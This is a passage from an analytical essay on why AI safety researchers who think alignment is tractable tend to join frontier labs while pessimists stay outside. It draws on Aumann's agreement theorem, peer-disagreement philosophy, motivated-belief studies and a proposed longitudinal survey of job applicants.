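Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in these situations should act alone less often. They could share their information first, or hold a vote and accept the result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the following February. People who cannot communicate could instead require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four.

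Voting raises the question of who should vote. People may be unable to carry out a project because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. A vote among those able to found a frontier lab would exclude many pessimists for this reason, along with almost everyone the lab could harm.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the recommendation. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that if other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, the curse may bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level. An employee who leaks evidence of danger risks losing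 her job, while someone who founds a lab may become very rich, so the case for restraint is stronger for founders than for whistleblowers.

### Why discussion does not settle the matter

If selection has made both groups overconfident, they should be able to correct each other by comparing estimates. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen completely different evidence.

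Two people's probabilities are common knowledge when each person knows the other's, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. Aumann gives an example in which two people know each other's probabilities, 1/2 and 1/3, and still disagree, because the second cannot be sure that the first knows hers. He says that if two people tell each other their probabilities and trust each other, the probabilities become common knowledge.

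He illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Both people first treat every possible bias as equally likely. Each then tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and the other tails, so their probabilities of heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement takes longer if neither person knows how many times the other has tossed the coin. Someone who gets three heads and one tail also arrives at 2/3, so the probability alone does not show how much evidence is behind it. Each person might then give more weight to her own tosses. But if they keep revising and announcing their probabilities, Aumann's result implies they will eventually agree.

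Safety researchers have hardly begun this process. None of the seven cases in the last section included a value for t. Even if everyone published one, an estimate of 0.6 might come from ten years of experiments or from one persuasive conversation. Lab staff may also be unable to reveal the results behind their estimates.

The most important condition is the shared prior. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that rational people's probabilities should differ only because their information differs. He notes that people who respect each other do disagree heartily, but he does not think this settles the matter against Harsanyi, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, who take a harder line on honest disagreement but acknowledge that Aumann's result needs many strong assumptions.

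Philosophers disagree about how you should respond when an "epistemic peer", someone equally well informed and equally good at judging the evidence, disagrees with you. On the conciliatory view, you should become less confident. On its best-known version, the equal weight view, you should treat your peer's judgement as just as likely to be right as your own. On the steadfast view, you may keep your belief, at least if you reasoned well, because someone else's mistake doesn't weaken your evidence. This is hard to apply because both peers usually think they are the one who reasoned well.

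Frances and Matheson (2018), in *Disagreement*, also describe positions on which the right response to disagreement depends on how strong each person's original reasons were, or on all the evidence, including the disagreement itself. They discuss the objection that the equal weight view defeats itself, because many able philosophers reject the view and so anyone who follows it should lose confidence in it.

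Optimists and pessimists about alignment can also deny that they are peers. A lab researcher may think that outsiders have seen too few experiments, and an outsider may think that the researcher's salary has affected her judgement. Either could be right, but both accusations are too easy to make, and they don't justify ignoring the other side when the main evidence for them is the disagreement itself.

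The coin example also suggests how far each person should move. Suppose one person has tossed the coin four times and got three heads, while the other has tossed it once and got tails. Their probabilities are again 2/3 and 1/3, but all five tosses together give 4/7, or about 0.57, which is closer to the estimate of the person with more evidence. If researchers could compare how much independent evidence each of them had, that would be a better reason to weight their estimates unequally than each person's confidence in her own judgement.

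### How much sorting would remain?

In the first worked example, the break-even probability was 0.5, so a researcher at t = 0.3 stayed outside and one at t = 0.6 joined the lab. Suppose each now moves partway towards the other's original estimate. The last two columns show how many more microdooms each would expect to avert at the lab than outside.

| Share of the gap each moves | Pessimist's t | Optimist's t | Lab's advantage for pessimist | Lab's advantage for optimist |
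|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | −16 | +8 |
| A tenth | 0.33 | 0.57 | −13.6 | +5.6 |
| A quarter | 0.375 | 0.525 | −10 | +2 |
| A third | 0.40 | 0.50 | −8 | 0 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.45 | −4 | −4 |

They still choose different jobs until each has moved a third of the way. Beyond that point, both should work outside the lab. If the break-even probability were 0.4, both would instead work at the lab past that point. Small concessions therefore don't change which job each chooses, but they make the choice less important. After moving a quarter of the way, the optimist expects only 2 extra microdooms from the lab job instead of 8, so a slightly better offer outside the lab should change her mind.

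In a larger group, sorting would also persist even if researchers moved their values of t well toward the group average. Suppose these values follow a bell curve with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.15. With a break-even probability of 0.5, 37% of researchers should join. If everyone moved halfway to the average, 25% still should. The figure would fall to 5% only if everyone moved 80% of the way.

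Even if everyone agreed about t, people would still be sorted by skill, like the engineer and the policy specialist earlier, and those with the same skills should not necessarily all do the same work. At the shared estimate of 0.45, one person at the lab and one outside together avert 27 microdooms, while two people outside avert 31. But if the second outsider would mostly duplicate the first one's work, that advantage of 4 microdooms could easily disappear, and the two would do better to split up again.

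### When one group works against the other

Bostrom and colleagues warn that people who disagree about a project may waste resources undoing each other's work in a "tug-o-war". Optimists and pessimists about alignment could do this over the speed of AI development. Suppose a lab researcher's work brings powerful AI forward by two days, and a campaigner delays it by two days. At the earlier rate of 27 microdooms per day, the campaigner averts about 55 microdooms, but this only cancels the researcher's spillover. If the researcher had found a project with no spillover, the campaigner's two days would have been a net gain.

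The waste comes from the part of each person's work that makes the other's less effective. The rest of their work need not cancel out, and a funder unsure whether current methods can work might reasonably support both.

The two could reduce this waste without agreeing about t. Suppose the lab researcher could choose a project that averts 50 microdooms if alignment is tractable but adds 20 if it is not, or one that averts 35 and adds none. The campaigner could oppose all lab work, including safety research, which adds 10 microdooms if alignment is tractable and averts 30 if it is not. Or he could campaign for limits on training that leave safety research alone, which averts 10 and 20. They value these choices as follows:

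| | Optimist's estimate (t = 0.6) | Pessimist's estimate (t = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Lab project with spillover | 22 | 1 |
| Lab project without spillover | 21 | 10.5 |
| Campaign against all lab work | 6 | 18 |
| Campaign for limits on training | 14 | 17 |
| Total if each follows their own estimate | 28 | 19 |
| Total if both compromise | 35 | 27.5 |

If each chooses the project they estimate is best, the researcher picks the one with spillover and the campaigner opposes all lab work. By their own estimates, each gives up 1 microdoom by compromising and gains at least 8 from the other's compromise. So both think the agreement makes a catastrophe less likely, although neither has changed their mind about alignment.

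The numbers are invented, but such bargains are possible whenever one side cares little about something that matters a lot to the other. The July letter from lab employees somewhat resembled such a bargain, since people who disagreed about whether to slow down now could all ask for the means to slow down later.

This kind of agreement is hard to keep. Each side could, by its own estimate, gain another microdoom by returning to its first choice while the other kept the agreement. The campaigner also can't easily tell whether a lab project has spillover, and the researcher's managers may use her results commercially regardless of what she promised. An independent evaluator with access to the lab could check some of this, and both sides would have a reason to want one.

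## How can sorting by strategy be told apart from motivated belief?

So far, each imaginary researcher has judged how hard alignment is and then chosen a job, but the order can also be reversed. Someone takes a lab job for the pay, the colleagues or the interesting problems, and later comes to believe that current methods can succeed. The size of the gap between insiders' and outsiders' risk estimates doesn't show which came first, because a wide gap can arise without any bias when people choose jobs based on noisy estimates.

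### Taking the job before forming the belief

The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published a well-known model of motivated belief among workers in a hazardous industry in 1982. Molnar and Loewenstein (2022), in *Thoughts and Players*, explain that even fully rational, perfectly informed workers in the model might choose to believe that accidents are rarer than they are. Taking precautions would mean thinking about accidents often, which is frightening. Workers who persuade themselves that the job is safe avoid the fear, but they also skip the precautions.

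In the summary by FEE, a free-market think tank, higher wages first attract workers to a dangerous job. The workers then convince themselves that it isn't dangerous, so they don't buy the safety equipment on offer.

*Crime and Punishment Again* (Dickens, 1986) applies the same idea to crime and states its assumptions: people can change their beliefs after a decision, they suffer if they are not sure enough that they decided correctly, and they must carry the new belief into later decisions. Without the last assumption, self-deception would have no downside, because people could believe something comforting on ordinary days and return to the truth whenever it mattered.

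Suppose a worker has already taken a dangerous job, and safety equipment will go on sale next year. Knowing the true risk until then would cost her the equivalent of $300 in worry. The equipment costs $100 and removes the risk, so facing the truth costs her $400 in total. If she believes the job is safe, she avoids the worry but won't buy the equipment, and her expected loss from accidents is $350. She therefore does better to fool herself. If the expected loss were $450, she would do better to face the truth. People in the model adopt a comforting belief only when its consequences cost them less than facing the truth would.

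For an AI researcher, the frightening thought is that her own work makes a catastrophe more likely, and the precaution might be to resign. But a factory worker who fools herself risks her own injury, while almost all the harm risked by a researcher who does so would fall on other people. In the first worked example, a researcher who put t, the probability that alignment is tractable with current methods, at 0.3 gave up 16 microdooms by joining the lab. That raises her own chance of dying in the catastrophe by 16 in a million, which a modest pay rise could outweigh. A campaigner who is wrong about the value of a halt would also suffer very little of the resulting harm. If the model is right, there are few beliefs that people can distort with less risk to themselves than these.

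Workers deny danger less than a simple reading of the model suggests. Viscusi reports in *Job Safety* that, among 496 workers, 24% of those in the safest industries called their jobs dangerous, compared with 100% of those in the most hazardous. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, describe evidence that workers see more risk where the actual risk is higher. Workers can still underestimate a danger they acknowledge, but outright denial seems rare. It would also be a strange charge against Anthropic, where senior researchers say publicly that AI could kill everyone. If staff there are fooling themselves, they are more likely to be doing so about whether their own work helps.

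Insiders might also underestimate a danger because they are used to it. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) describes studies in which construction workers and railway shunters underestimated the risks of their routine tasks and overestimated those of unfamiliar or notorious ones. Lab staff who see models misbehave in small ways every day could grow relaxed about it, even with no motive to believe the models are safe. But familiarity would mostly affect their view of everyday failures, and should do less to make them hopeful about a superintelligence that nobody has seen.

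### What happens when chance picks the side

Assigning people to employers at random would be the clearest test of whether a job changes beliefs. Nobody can do that with AI labs, but debating competitions come fairly close, because the organisers tell each team which side to argue, whatever its members think.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, covering 19 motions on subjects such as immigration and the regulation of technology companies. The debaters learned their side, prepared for 15 minutes and answered questions just before they spoke. They estimated the probability of factual statements that, if true, would help one side. They also estimated how likely one side was to win most of the debates on the same motion in other rooms, which measured their confidence in the case rather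 than in themselves. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

Before they knew the motions, debaters on the two sides had the same average beliefs. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated facts that helped their own side as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. The gap in confidence was 5.9 points, and each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. There was no clear difference in donations.

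Debating didn't bring the two sides' views back together. After an hour of argument, the gap in factual beliefs was about 5 points and the gap in confidence about 8, even though debaters could now list more arguments for the other side. Raising the prize for accurate answers from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. Experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs but no less in their confidence. The competitions' expert judges predicted the effect, so knowing about the bias evidently doesn't eliminate it.

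Part of the cause seems to be innocent, in that it doesn't require people to find their conclusions comfortable. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters spent more effort on arguments for their own side and then didn't correct for this. An interpretability researcher who spends every day trying to make a method work will likewise collect reasons why it might, and someone campaigning for a halt will collect reasons why it won't.

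The two sides moved about equally, so each shifted by roughly 3.6 points. The resulting gap of 7.2 points would be about a quarter of the difference between the pessimist and the optimist in the earlier example, who put t at 0.3 and 0.6. But if merely considering a lab job raised everyone's t by 3.6 points, the share of researchers who should join by their own estimates would rise from 37% to 46% in the earlier bell curve, where t averaged 0.45 and the break-even probability was 0.5. The share would rise this much because many people are close to the threshold.

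Years in a job could have a much larger effect than 15 minutes of preparation, or a smaller one, since a researcher has time to notice evidence against her view. Laboratory experiments on similar questions have found effects nearly five times as large on average, but Schwardmann and colleagues suspect that publication bias and the choice of especially divisive topics inflated them. An exact replication of one of these experiments, in which people negotiated a settlement in a mock trial, found an effect about half the original size.

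### Pay and belief

Money can also shift beliefs. *Persuasion and self-persuasion* (2020) describes an experiment in which people became more confident about their intelligence test results after learning that they could earn money by persuading others they had done well. This happened even though they were betting on their own results and stood to lose by being overconfident.

Schwardmann and colleagues list several other studies. In a 2017 study, financial advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. In a 2020 study, all the advisers could earn the same commission, but some learned of it before assessing the product and others afterwards. The timing changed their stated beliefs by 34 points, so the difference came from how they had looked at the evidence. Outside the laboratory, squatters in a 2007 study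 who received legal title to their land became more favourable to free markets. The allocation was close to random, which makes this study the nearest parallel to owning company shares.

Higher pay doesn't necessarily lead to more self-deception. In 1959, the psychologist Leon Festinger, who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, ran an experiment with a colleague in which people did a boring task and then told others that it was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points more interesting than those paid nothing, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to tell the lie, while people who had told it for $1 needed to believe it.

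A lab researcher who admits she is there for the money might therefore see the risks quite clearly, while a colleague who joined to save the world could have the strongest need to believe in the work. The 1959 and 2017 experiments each had no more than 100 participants, so they are more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for estimating the size of the effects.

### What people in the labs have noticed

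Rogero thinks the pressure to push the frontier can distort everything lab employees think, do and say, and cites Richard Ngo, a former research scientist at OpenAI, as someone who noticed this firsthand. Ngo was in a good position to see it, but one person's impression can't show how common it is.

Zarkesh (2026) gives a fuller account in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to about August 2026 in non-safety roles, first training models to use computers and later leading a team that built research infrastructure. One reason for leaving was doubt that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. Over the next three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere in the field and was surprised by how much they changed what had seemed obvious. Zarkesh writes, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning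 until I left."

Zarkesh came to distrust pessimism about other companies, not optimism about alignment. Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier largely by saying that it cannot trust anyone else to lead, so the better its rivals look, the weaker the justification becomes. Zarkesh thinks this gives both the company and individuals a reason to keep thinking badly of those rivals. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to suspect that their work does harm, and a bias is hard to notice when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share it.

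Such a bias could change where people work without affecting t. In the earlier example with a possible halt, lowering the chance that a halt is feasible from 30% to 10% cut the break-even probability from 0.43 to 0.20. A researcher at t = 0.3 would therefore switch from staying out to joining only by becoming more cynical about OpenAI and China. Coxon, who gave up his unvested Anthropic shares when he resigned, had also complained of paranoia about OpenAI and China.

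Zarkesh's letter is more credible because it is generous. Zarkesh calls Anthropic's founding premise sincere and praises the company for publishing alignment research and delaying its next large training run. But Zarkesh is still describing a former state of mind from memory. Someone who has just left a valuable job also has a motive to believe that staying so long was wrong, and Zarkesh had moved from one group of colleagues to another. The letter is good evidence that a change of surroundings changed Zarkesh's beliefs, but weaker evidence about which set of beliefs was distorted.

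Carlsmith expected problems like these before he joined Anthropic. He prepared his finances and planned to stay in touch with people outside the company. He had also published many of his core views on AI, so he and his readers could later see how those views had changed. That record is the most useful of his precautions for telling the explanations apart, because he can't revise it later. But he left himself free to be persuaded by his colleagues, which is sensible because refusing would also mean rejecting good arguments. His precautions might therefore reveal a change in his views without showing whether evidence or comfort caused it. He acknowledged that some risk from financial incentives would remain.

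Giving the money away reduces the temptation to think well of an employer but doesn't remove it. A commenter on Carlsmith's post had made a legally binding pledge to give half of some employer shares to charity and expected to donate most of the rest, but had not yet had a chance to sell any. Someone in that position stands to gain less personally if the company does well, but their charities would still receive more, which might give an altruist just as strong a reason to think well of it.

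### Reasons for outsiders to be gloomy

Outsiders also have a stake in what they believe about risk. An organisation that exists to prevent a catastrophe would struggle to raise money if its staff concluded that the labs had the problem under control. A writer known for predicting doom would lose an audience, and perhaps some friends, by becoming hopeful. By Dickens's assumptions, a researcher who gave up $1 million by turning down a lab job has a strong motive to convince herself that the job would have been harmful, and the motive gets stronger the more she doubts her choice.

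Believing in doom is unpleasant, so fear alone should make people too optimistic wherever they work. But Molnar and Loewenstein describe the psychologist Robert Abelson's argument that people value beliefs much as they value possessions. They may value a belief because their friends share it, because few others do, or because it is extreme. A bleak view of AI can appeal to a member of a small, close group for all three reasons.

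Money and excitement also affect people outside the labs. Carlsmith owned publicly traded AI-linked shares before he joined Anthropic, as many outsiders do. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, describes a mixture of fear and greed that had been paralysing at Anthropic three years earlier and had since spread through the San Francisco Bay Area. Vendrov thinks people there are no longer thinking clearly. Independent groups in the area might share the labs' mood even if they receive no money from them.

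A fair test therefore has to apply to both sides. The debating results suggest grouping people by job as well as by employer. A lab's lobbyist and a campaign group's spokesperson are both paid to argue, so their views should diverge faster than those of two engineers who rarely have to persuade anyone.

### Five ways to tell the explanations apart

Sorting and motivated belief would leave different traces.

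| | If people sort by belief | If belief follows comfort | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the gap appear? | Before people want a particular job | Once they want the job or have it | Very weak |
| Do people move when their beliefs change? | Yes, in both directions | Seldom, because they adjust the belief instead | Moderate that some do |
| Which questions show the gap? | Those that affect the choice of job | Also any fact that is comforting to believe | Weak |
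| Does it grow with shares and time in the job? | Not much, though pessimists may leave | Probably | Weak and mixed |
| Who forecasts better? | Neither group, unless one is better informed | Each group errs in its own favour | None |

Hardly anyone has data on when safety researchers became optimistic about AI risk. Carlsmith's impression on joining Anthropic suggests that his new colleagues were more optimistic than he was, but not when they became so. Surveying job applicants would help, though some may have talked themselves into optimism while preparing for the interview. Ruling that out would require surveying people years earlier, perhaps as students.

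Benton, Coxon and Zarkesh all left Anthropic within a few weeks of each other, and each had serious doubts about where the AI race was heading. So some people do act on their beliefs, even when it means giving up a job. But those who lost confidence and stayed have mostly said nothing, and Zarkesh notes that few people leave. Many of the employees who told Axios that their companies could not safely release their strongest models still worked there. They may have stayed because of motivated reasoning, or because they think, as Hubinger may, that the lack of a solution is a reason to keep looking for one. Moves into labs would be just as informative. A pessimist who became hopeful about alignment and then joined a lab would be good evidence for sorting, but Carlsmith is not an example because he joined without becoming hopeful.

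In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems are hard but solvable with its approaches, and that things look grim to people who believe the problems are much harder than that. If so, people's opinions of the company depend mainly on how tractable they think the problems are, as the sorting explanation requires. But someone who already likes Anthropic might also decide for that reason that its approaches can solve the problems.

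Other differences between lab staff and outsiders can arise without bias. A researcher who works through the whole calculation will join a lab only if the total is favourable, so lab staff should also be more hopeful than outsiders about spillover and replaceability. The debating study suggests a better test, which is to ask about dull, checkable facts that favour one side. Lab staff could estimate how much of their company's computing power went to safety last year, and campaigners could estimate how many voters support a pause. Honest sorting gives neither group much reason to err in its own favour. Zarkesh describes unfair views about rivals, which are the kind of error this test is meant to find, but this is only one person's account.

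Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried counts against the simple view that optimism grows with wealth, since senior people usually own more shares. Even if people with more shares were more optimistic, the shares might not be the cause. *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) cites research showing that chief executives who overestimate their ability to raise the share price hold on to their stock options for too long. In that case, the optimism explains the holdings. Time in the job is also hard to interpret, because long-serving staff have seen more evidence as well. A better test would compare colleagues who do the same work but joined a few months apart, before and after a funding round that made new share grants much less valuable.

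A stock market listing would offer another test. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose their risks to investors before going public, and Anthropic had filed its prospectus by late October. Once employees can sell their shares, their wealth no longer has to depend on the company. If owning shares was making them more optimistic, those who sell the most should become more worried afterwards. The evidence would be imperfect, because people who are already worried have more reason to sell.

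If insiders are more hopeful because they know more, they should make better forecasts. If they are fooling themselves, they should do well on neutral questions but err in one direction on questions that bear on their work. For example, they might be too confident that the next model will pass a test for hidden goals, while campaigners might be too confident that a government will soon limit training. There seems to be no public comparison of the two groups on such questions. Forecasts about extinction can't be used for this comparison because nobody will be able to score them in time.

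### A study that would settle more

An independent team could follow several hundred job applicants at frontier labs, evaluators, government institutes and campaign groups. Everyone would answer the same questions before hearing whether they had got the job, and again every six months for four or five years, even after leaving. They would give their t, using one agreed definition of success, and the other inputs to the calculation. They would also answer some checkable factual questions, make short-term forecasts, and say what value of t would make them change jobs.

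The most informative comparison is between applicants a lab only just accepted and those it only just rejected. They should be similar in skill and in their hopes for alignment, so if their beliefs were close before the decision and drifted apart afterwards, the decision probably caused the drift. Some of the drift could come from rejected applicants thinking less of the lab's work because they were turned down. Data on people who declined an offer and people who never applied would help to show how much.

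The small number of safety researchers at the labs is a serious problem for such a study. A simple comparison needs about 230 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, the size that Schwardmann and colleagues found for factual beliefs. Asking the same people before and after reduces this to about 120 if the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, but the labs may have had only about 90 full-time technical safety staff in 2025. Detecting an effect of about 0.87 standard deviations, the average in the earlier laboratory studies, would take only about 20 people in each group. A study of realistic size could therefore rule out a very large effect of lab employment, but it might miss a modest one that is still large enough to change some people's decisions.

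Even a clear result would leave open whether accepted applicants became more hopeful because they saw encouraging experiments or because hope was comfortable. People who later leave can help distinguish these explanations. A former employee still remembers the experiments, so beliefs based on them should mostly survive her departure, while beliefs sustained by comfort should fade over the next year or so. By that test, Zarkesh's experience looks more like comfort. The study would need dozens of former employees, including some who left for reasons unrelated to AI risk, such as a partner's job in another city.

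The labs would also have to cooperate without seeing anyone's answers. Employees who feared a leak might give the company's view instead of their own, and campaigners might exaggerate if they expected the results to make news.

### How the explanations reinforce each other

Sorting and motivated belief can occur together. In the bell-curve example, researchers who join have an average t of 0.60 and those who stay out average 0.36, a gap of 0.24 from sorting alone. If each group then moves 3.6 points in the direction that suits it, as the debaters did, the gap grows to about 0.31, and sorting still accounts for more than three quarters of it.

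Motivated belief is the smaller effect, but it can do disproportionate damage because it makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a researcher joins a lab when her estimate, t, is 0.52, just above her break-even probability of 0.5. The job gradually raises her estimate to about 0.56. Then a disappointing result lowers it by 4 points, to about 0.52, and she stays. Without the earlier drift, her estimate would have fallen to 0.48 and she would have left. She sorted herself honestly when she joined, and she would truthfully say that she had taken the bad news into account.

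An outsider who starts just below the threshold can get stuck in the same way, ignoring good news that would otherwise have led her to join a lab. By the time new recruits join either group, its doubters have lost their doubts or left. The members' agreement looks to a newcomer like many independent judgements, although much of it may come from how the group formed.
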